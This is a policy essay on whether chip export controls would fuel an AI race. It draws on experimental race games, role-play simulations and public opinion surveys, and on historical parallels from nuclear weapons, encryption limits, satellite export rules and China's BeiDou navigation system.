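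Reassurance through actions works somewhat better. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2021) describes laboratory games based on a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which peaceful players can signal their intentions this way. The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted, but players cooperated less often than in his model, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start. A concession on chips would therefore help least when relations are already bad.

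Talking face to face may also matter. Abbe describes a study in which pairs of Canadians negotiated through several rounds of a simulated arms race, each trying to maximise their own gains. Pairs in which both players took the other's perspective earned more in total and ended more peacefully, while pairs who felt more sympathy for each other had fewer peaceful outcomes. Unlike the survey respondents, these players could check their guesses about the other side by asking.

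Citizens don't set policy, but two findings make their survey answers more relevant to governments. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that the two differed less in how they made decisions than political scientists tend to assume. In three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. However, officials deciding on an embargo also have intelligence reports, budgets and months to think.

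### A race between speed and safety

Naval standoffs are a poor model of AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a closer one, an online game in which 338 people played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. They also earned points in every round:

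| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

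Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

The payoffs may explain the first failure. In the most dangerous version of a nine-round race, where the maximum risk is 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect 99 points, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

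The study's main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han added afterwards. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

An embargo is meant to leave a rival behind, so it matters whether falling behind makes players reckless. The evidence that it does is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for a player's first move and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely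 to choose Unsafe again.

The copying effect has stronger statistical support, and it fits the worry that one side's haste spreads to the other. But every pair in the game competed under the same rules, and no player could deny a rival anything. The experiment therefore can't show how players respond to an embargo rather than to a fast-moving rival. It also left out harm to bystanders, which is the main reason to want AI developers to be careful.

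### Role-played races

Role-playing exercises let players block, spy on and bargain with one another. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and discuss them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, they assign their researchers and choose policies, openly or in secret.

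Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from think tanks, universities, AI companies and insurers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 games included people who were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

The three facilitators didn't publish counts of what happened, but they did describe how common each pattern was.

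| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when research was public | Almost always |
| Teams stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| Teams deceived others while condemning deceit in public | Most games |
| Governments raced directly, often by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
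| Teams agreed to slow down or build AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
| A team delayed its final system because of safety fears | Never |

The last row is striking because facilitators explicitly offered teams that choice in almost every game, and many players already worried about AI safety. But the game may have pushed them towards it, because building the system was a way to win and the game was about to end. A team that waited would probably lose, whereas a real government could wait another year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed companies to outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the games can't be evidence that companies would do so in reality.

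The games are more useful for showing how controls could go wrong. When a team kept its research secret, its success often depended on whether it could keep hackers out. Thefts late in the game could suddenly erase a lead, which often made the endgame less stable. A secret build-up of cyber power also seemed more destabilising than an open build-up of military force. But companies raced hardest when they could all see what the others had discovered.

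In the games, cutting off chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the teams more suspicious of one another. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its forces seized the factories that make most advanced chips. In these games the chip shortage turned an AI race into a military conflict, although the worst-hit companies were usually American.

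Nationalisation went better in the games than critics of a Manhattan Project for AI might expect. The facilitators thought teams had the best chance of a good outcome when governments controlled their companies and had also agreed to cooperate, because each government could then make its companies comply. Few games reached that point, and cheating could still break the agreement. American elections also commonly caused agreements to collapse, because a new president could abandon a predecessor's commitments. Agreements did best when teams had recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and set up strict verification.

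The facilitators offered these explanations, and the players might have given different ones. The same three people helped design the game, ruled on whether moves succeeded and later wrote up their impressions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. None of the 35 games with a physical venue took place in China, so most of the moves by "China" were probably outsiders' guesses about how the Chinese government would behave. Those moves are therefore weak evidence on whether American controls would provoke it.

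### What the two publics want

Many Americans seem to want the US to lead in AI without supporting every restriction on foreign access. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported broad support for staying ahead. But only 23 per cent of Americans would ban Chinese researchers from working at US institutions, according to the Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washingtons tough approach* (2026). Support for a ban was 34 per cent among Republicans and 16 per cent among Democrats.

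The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, favours engagement with China, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. American Compass, a conservative think tank that has published its own plan for chip export controls, has the opposite leaning. In May 2026, it and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans. Respondents saw China as a rival or adversary, yet 59 per cent said that opening and integrating the two countries' markets had been mostly positive. This finding is more believable because it does not fit well with the sponsor's position.

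Chinese respondents are also suspicious of the United States but want to trade with it. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, a survey from April to June 2025, only 17 per cent saw the United States as a friend, but the public wanted both cooperation and containment. Tsinghua University's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* found that respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development but still supported economic cooperation with it.

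Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, surveyed 2,506 people in China for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that the public would support retaliation against new US tariffs or export sanctions, even if retaliating hurt China's own economy. The most popular form of retaliation was restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need.

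This is good evidence that export controls cause resentment in China, but retaliation isn't the same as racing. Chinese respondents may also be wary of criticising their government to a pollster, and they get much of their news from media it controls. According to the specialists in CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*, which assessed US-China relations entering 2026, China sometimes seemed to be answering American measures in kind and sometimes to be seeking an advantage in negotiations.

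Support for shared rules on AI is stronger than talk of a race suggests. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries, including China, that measured how different features of AI regulation affected people's support for it. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Preferences varied somewhat between countries, and at least one effect was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). A general preference for international rules also does not show that people would keep to them if they suspected a rival of cheating.

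Leaders may also misjudge what their voters want. Kertzer and other colleagues compared American foreign-policy elites with the public in seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was, and they underestimated how much cues from international organisations would affect people's views. An American president could therefore reject a joint agreement on AI as unpopular when voters would have accepted it.

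## The atomic bomb and nuclear power

The history of nuclear technology can show what governments do when they believe their survival is at stake, which surveys and games can't. Governments tried almost every kind of fortress-style control on the technology. They kept research secret, bought up uranium, shut out allies and gave the state a monopoly on reactors. But as Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), this is only one history, and a single shock could have changed how it ended. What leaders knew and believed when they made each decision is therefore better evidence than the outcome.

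### The race that Germany had left

Early in the Second World War, the refugee scientists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain, warned that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in 1938, and according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), the German and American programmes were at a similar stage until 1942.

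In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States had any. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. That summer the United States moved from research to production, at almost the same time as Germany decided not to.

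The German physicists knew that a bomb was possible. But when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg what the work would need, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*. Historians generally accept that German officials and scientists thought nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. The German project never employed more than about a thousand people.

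German secrecy kept the Americans afraid. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist spying for Britain in Berlin, heard of the German decision within days, but Allied intelligence agencies did not share the news, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed* (2018), a popular account. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no progress, and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rule out a German bomb while any evidence for one remained unexplained.

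Secrecy on the Allied side had a more useful effect, because it kept the Germans complacent. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) quotes a conversation among captured German physicists that British agents secretly recorded two days before Hiroshima. Walther Gerlach, who had led the German project at the end of the war, told the others that they had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium. If Hitler's government had known the size of the Manhattan Project, it would have had a strong reason to reconsider its own programme, although it was short of workers and materials. A rival can't race against a programme it hasn't noticed, and in this case that was plainly a good thing.

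Better intelligence about Germany might have changed the American programme in 1942, when fear of Germany was the main argument for spending so much, but by 1944 it was probably too late. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with Germany, and in June he described that race in the past tense. The work continued, with Japan as the likely target. Wellerstein notes that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory when the German threat faded.

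### Britain and the 1946 Act

According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain was the first country to decide to build a bomb, in 1941. Its leaders thought they were ahead and showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and now the Americans were reluctant to share. The two countries pooled their work in August 1943. In 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone else in the American government.

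Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act. It made passing on "restricted data", civil as well as military, a crime punishable by death. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had helped make the bill stricter. According to the UK Defence Journal, Senator Brien McMahon later apologised to Churchill and said the Act would never have happened if Congress had known of the wartime agreement.

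The order of events is the best guide to how much the Act mattered. Most of the dates below come from the British Academy's *Chronology*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | Prime Minister Clement Attlee tells ministers that the answer to an atomic bomb on London is one on another great city |
| December 1945 | Ministers approve a reactor to make plutonium |
| August 1946 | The United States passes the Atomic Energy Act |
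| January 1947 | Attlee and five ministers secretly approve work on atomic weapons |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1957 | Britain tests its first megaton hydrogen bomb |
| August 1958 | An agreement between the two countries to share nuclear weapons information takes effect |

British ministers approved the plutonium reactor eight months before the Act, so the Act can't have caused that decision. The wish for independence was older still. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned against relying on the Americans to build the bomb, because he did not want to be at the mercy of a neighbour, however much he trusted it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, later insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Brown places that remark at the January 1947 meeting, but the British Academy places it in October 1946, when two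 economic ministers, neither of whom was at the January meeting, objected that the country could not afford a uranium enrichment plant costing £30–40 million.

With a reliable American guarantee and full access to the technology, however, a British government might have settled for the ability to make atomic bombs without building any. American cooperation was already shrinking before the Act. In April 1946 President Truman told Attlee that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant, and NATO was more than two years away. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, endorses the official historian Margaret Gowing's conclusion that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. Churchill, back in office in 1951, still wondered whether Britain needed bombs or only the ability to make them,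 until Cherwell persuaded him that it needed the bombs.

Britain was already likely to build a bomb, and the cutoff probably made that certain and more expensive. This case therefore doesn't show that denying a country technology creates ambitions it didn't already have. Britain and the United States didn't arm against each other, although by 1954 British leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to restrain the United States, whose threats of massive retaliation alarmed them.

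The Act's supporters were right that Britain was a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist at Los Alamos, had given bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, was also a Soviet spy. Fuchs's exposure in 1950 ended the slim chance of a joint weapons programme. But he had passed on the designs before the Act existed, so it came too late to protect them. The United States, alarmed by the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, resumed sharing atomic information with Britain. By then Britain had its own bombs, and the Americans had more to gain from sharing.

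### The Soviet programme

Soviet physicists were working on fission before the Manhattan Project began. In early 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the government to start a military programme, against the advice of leading scientists in Moscow. Two other physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They used a method that Peierls had published after wondering whether publishing it was wise.

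Secrecy also gave information away. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear research had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. That September Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. Accounts differ on which foreign programme most influenced this decision. Holloway mentions a report of German work, while an archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credits intelligence on the British and American effort.

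Years of American secrecy had produced only a modest Soviet research project. In May 1945 it had perhaps a thousand people, and its leaders asked for about 400 more for the main laboratory. The American use of the bomb turned it into a crash programme. On 20 August, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way. This suggests that a rival's proven success fuels an arms race far more than its secrecy does.

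Groves also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium, which is the closest nuclear parallel to a chip embargo. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control, and American bombers had hit the plant that made Germany's uranium metal. Soviet leaders knew about all of this.

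Being denied uranium hurt the Soviet bomb project at first. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton's team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. With the 1,000 tons as well, the project might have moved faster still. But in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany. Denial greatly increased the resources needed to build the bomb, but Stalin committed them. About half of those 600,000 people were mining uranium or looking for it.

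Spies gave the Soviet Union more help than Groves's campaign could offset. A British report explaining how to build a uranium bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, though Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick. Fuchs later supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

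The United States gave the Soviet bomb program some help openly. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that Groves thought would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. When Groves removed a passage about an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

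Secrecy misled American leaders too. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had no good uranium and would need many years to build a bomb. His rules on who could discuss what kept scientists who disagreed, including Szilard and the government's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, from challenging him properly. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Another, from January 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs because its drafters did not know how many existed; the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

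American ignorance of Soviet progress may have helped prevent a war. While the United States was the only country with the bomb, several American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Zaidi and Dafoe think that reliable news of Soviet progress could have strengthened their case. Overconfidence helped to keep the peace, as did a public tired of war, an air force that lacked targets, and a stockpile of only about 50 bombs in 1948. This supports the worry of Rendall and colleagues that a race is most dangerous when a shift in power is visible.

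### Could sharing or international control have prevented the race?

During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb and treat it as a common danger. They refused. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, but Stalin already knew about the bomb from spies.

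Holloway began his research in sympathy with Bohr but ended up disagreeing with him. He believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman did. A franker statement from Truman might have left less bitterness, but Stalin could also have taken it as a threat. The two governments then did not discuss the substance of the problem until June 1946.

By then Stalin's crash programme was ten months old. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, proposed an international agency to control uranium mining and the other dangerous stages of production. The United States would scrap its bombs once the agency was working. Baruch had adapted the plan from one drafted largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, adding penalties for violators, which no country could veto.

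The main difficulty was the order of the steps. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep making bombs until the last step, when it would give them up. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to show both at the start. The Soviet counterproposal would have reversed the order by banning the bomb first. In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it.

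Neither side wanted a deal very much. Stalin would not accept a plan that might preserve an American advantage even briefly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and American officials increasingly thought they could and should keep the monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Andrei Gromyko, who had led the Soviet side, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

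Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. One structural cause was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength.

The historical record therefore gives little support to the idea that openness alone would have prevented the race, or to the hope that a lead brings safety. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, much longer than any lead one American AI company now has over another, but the monopoly did not lead to a lasting agreement. American leaders thought they had plenty of time, so they saw little reason to compromise.

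### Reactors and Atoms for Peace

The 1946 Act is also relevant to the delay claim. It made the US government the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the reactors that produced it in quantity. A private company could not own a power reactor, and much of the information needed to design one was secret.

The United States was slow to build civil power stations given its head start. An experimental American reactor generated electricity in 1951, but the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear plant to its grid in 1954 and Britain opened a larger one in 1956. The first full-scale American plant started operating in December 1957.

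President Eisenhower began to loosen the monopoly with his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept owning the fuel for another ten years. It also let the United States share civil technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons and accepted checks, which an international agency later took over. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments released a large amount of reactor research that they had kept secret.

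American companies did not rush to build nuclear plants once the government monopoly ended, which suggests that the monopoly was not the main obstacle. Coal was cheap, the technology was immature, and insurers would not cover a serious accident. Congress addressed the insurance problem in 1957 by capping the industry's liability, but no American utility ordered a large nuclear plant on cost grounds alone until 1963. State control probably delayed civil nuclear power by a few years at most.

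Nuclear power's association with weapons may also have held it back more gradually. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that nuclear power lost the public's trust partly because people linked it with the bomb, even though nuclear power had killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They fear that a secret military AI project would make the public distrust AI in the same way. But American utilities ordered most of their reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, when the bomb was still a recent memory. High costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed heavily to the industry's later decline.

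A more serious problem was that sharing nuclear technology helped more countries build bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. Pakistan built its bomb with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took from a European enrichment project in the Netherlands. Promises of peaceful use were hard to enforce once a country had the equipment and trained staff.

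Helping a country develop civil nuclear power could also give the supplier influence over it. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for military protection and reactor supplies, to abandon work that could have led to nuclear weapons. A complete embargo would have given the United States less leverage, because it could not have threatened to cut off reactor supplies.

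### How many countries got the bomb

Few countries have nuclear weapons, which critics who say that denial always fails have to explain. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a bomb, and Israel probably had one without a known test. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A tenth, South Africa, built a few and then dismantled them.

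Export controls helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After India's test, the main supplier countries agreed on stricter rules for nuclear exports, and most governments already found it expensive and difficult to build an enrichment plant alone. But Kennedy was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed, so his forecast isn't a reliable estimate of what would have happened without export controls. Many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one, often because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them.

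The system combined denial with an incentive, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries civil nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. According to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, that bargain became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The record is good evidence that controls on a scarce material can work for decades when rivals enforce them together. It gives much less support to one great power's attempt to hold back another, which in the nuclear case worked for four years.

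### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear cases apply best to AI where they concern how leaders behave, because that behavior does not depend on nuclear physics. With either technology, officials can misjudge a secretive rival, resent a supplier that cuts them off, or overestimate their own lead because few people are allowed to question the estimate.

The technologies differ in ways that mostly make AI harder to control. A bomb has one use, while hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same AI model, so denying access to AI gives up more benefits. Governments owned and funded early nuclear work, but private companies build most advanced AI and publish or sell much of it. Chessen and Martell think AI spread so widely after 2017 that trying to lock up the knowledge will probably fail. Theft is also more damaging. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to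 build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing, although running it widely still takes a lot of computing power.

Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons also add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. Without one, two AI rivals may find it harder to agree that they have enough capability.

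Specialised chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. They are physical, countable and necessary for training large models, which is why several proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear controls. In one respect, chips are easier to keep from a rival than uranium was. Soviet prospectors could find ore once Stalin made it a priority, but a country that wants to make advanced chips needs machines that few companies can build.

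The comparison is flawed because a bomb of a given design needs a fixed amount of plutonium, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance. Kurchatov's 1949 copy of the American bomb needed as much plutonium as Oppenheimer's had in 1945. But a country with too few chips for a certain model this year may have enough for an equally good one two years later.

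## Encryption, satellites, navigation and Cold War computers

Controls on encryption, satellites, navigation and computers are a closer guide to AI than controls on nuclear weapons, because banks, broadcasters, shipping companies and factories buy these technologies, while enriched uranium has almost no private buyers. When a government withholds a product with a large civil market, its own exporters lose sales and foreign firms gain customers. Critics often say that countries built their own versions because the United States shut them out. Testing that claim requires knowing what each country was planning before the controls.

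### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key can therefore take 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one.

Before 1996 the United States treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, and the State Department controlled its export, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez used idle office computers for most of the work of breaking a message that the weak version had encrypted, which took him eight days.

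Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they planned to develop "key recovery", which would let a third party retrieve a customer's key. The government gave up most of this system in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a replacement that combined a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences that let the government check sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

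By then customers could buy strong encryption in many other countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries seventeen months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, and the foreign products were on average as good as American ones. A hostile government or a careful criminal could therefore encrypt messages despite the American export limits. The limits may still have kept a good deal of ordinary foreign traffic readable by American intelligence agencies, but no public evidence shows how valuable that was.

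The survey doesn't show that the limits created the foreign industry. The internet was growing fast, so foreign firms would have written more encryption software anyway. In December 1997 American companies still made 963 encryption products, more than all foreign firms combined. A lobby group that opposed the limits paid for part of the survey.

The German company Brokat is better evidence. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market, according to a presidential advisory group quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the US export limits cost American firms sales of banking software as well as encryption. Foreign rivals also told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The key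 recovery policy made this rumour easy to believe.

The export limits did their most lasting damage to security. A browser and a website agree on a cipher at the start of each connection, and American software had to include weak "export-grade" options for foreign customers. Many programmers never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using an export-grade key, break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. More than a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the US National Security Agency's. Two months later another team announced Logjam, an attack that forced a similar downgrade in a different method of agreeing on keys.

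FREAK also depended on programming errors in browsers, so the export limits were only one of its causes. But both flaws exposed Americans fifteen years after the limits ended, because the encryption weakened for foreigners was still in the software that everyone used.

### Satellites

In the mid-1990s two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, joined the investigations, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice would improve China's missiles. The United States had moved commercial satellites from the munitions list to lighter Commerce Department rules in 1996, but Congress voted in 1998 to move them back. From 1999, the State Department's arms export rules, known as ITAR, applied to satellites and many of their parts, even when the customer was an ally.

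American manufacturers lost market share soon afterwards, though estimates of the loss vary by measure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites a fall in the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. SatNews (2009) reported an industry association's claim that the American share of the export market fell from about 70 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The Space Review reported a fall from 83 to 50 per cent for commercial satellites, and cautioned that the rule was not the only cause.

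European firms used the rule as a selling point. From 2002, France's Alcatel Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no controlled American parts, that customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. In the Bureau's survey, 128 American organisations said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors. One described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

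Hoffner (2020) disputes this account in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. The American share of manufacturing revenue had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The early 2000s were also bad for the whole industry. The dot-com crash helped to bankrupt the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and Teledesic abandoned its plans for a large network.

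The statistics also lag behind orders, usually by at least three years, because they record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. Customers therefore ordered many of the satellites in the 1996–98 baseline while the earlier munitions rules applied. The State Department also found that the most profitable model in the satellite line advertised as ITAR-free contained controlled American parts, whose makers had failed to get licences, and by 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the line.

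Hoffner's figures are strong evidence that the rule did no permanent damage to the American industry, but weaker evidence that it did no harm at all, since the share might have recovered sooner or gone higher without it. Exporters told the Bureau that controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, but these were their own guesses, and they had an interest in looser rules. An earlier survey found losses of $2.35 billion from 2003 to 2006, which Hoffner puts at 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of its total revenue. The rule probably hurt exporters noticeably and the industry as a whole only slightly.

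The survey also gives some direct evidence for the delay claim. Among the 46 universities that used the export system, 28 per cent had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9 per cent of companies. That is only about thirteen universities, but some had dropped projects with foreign universities or foreign staff, and one could no longer launch student experiments on foreign rockets. A large company found the rules so hard to interpret that it refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite firm, although the firm said the magnets were not controlled.

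The U.S. Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that two types of satellite on the munitions list were not critical to national security. Congress let most commercial satellites return to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China. The rule was originally meant to slow Chinese missile development, but Hoffner points out that nobody had properly studied whether it did. The clearest reaction was a commercial race among allies, with European companies competing for customers, rather than an arms race.

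### Satellite navigation

The US armed forces built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and, until May 2000, deliberately degraded its civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Civilian users partly overcame this by using ground stations that measured the error and broadcast corrections. The US Coast Guard ran some of these stations.

The popular origin story of BeiDou, China's rival to GPS, begins in 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and two of them vanished from its tracking system. Some in China suspected that the United States had tampered with GPS. A retired senior officer called the incident an "unforgettable humiliation" and said it prompted China to build its own system, according to Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*.

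The planning dates are inconsistent with his account. China Daily traces the idea to a project called Lighthouse 1, which Chinese engineers worked on from about 1970 until the authorities closed it in 1980 for lack of money and technology. In 1983, scientists led by Chen Fangyun proposed a cheaper system with two satellites, and tested the idea in 1989. The government approved BeiDou in February 1994, two years before the missile test, and launched the first satellite in October 2000.

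The story of a GPS cutoff may still explain why BeiDou later grew so large. The 1994 plan covered only China's region, and China went on to spend billions of yuan on a global system. Chinese officers have said repeatedly that the country needs its own signal because Washington could switch GPS off. But the 1994 decision already aimed to reduce China's reliance on foreign networks, so fear of a cutoff was a motive for BeiDou before any cutoff is supposed to have happened. That fear would have existed as long as the US armed forces ran GPS.

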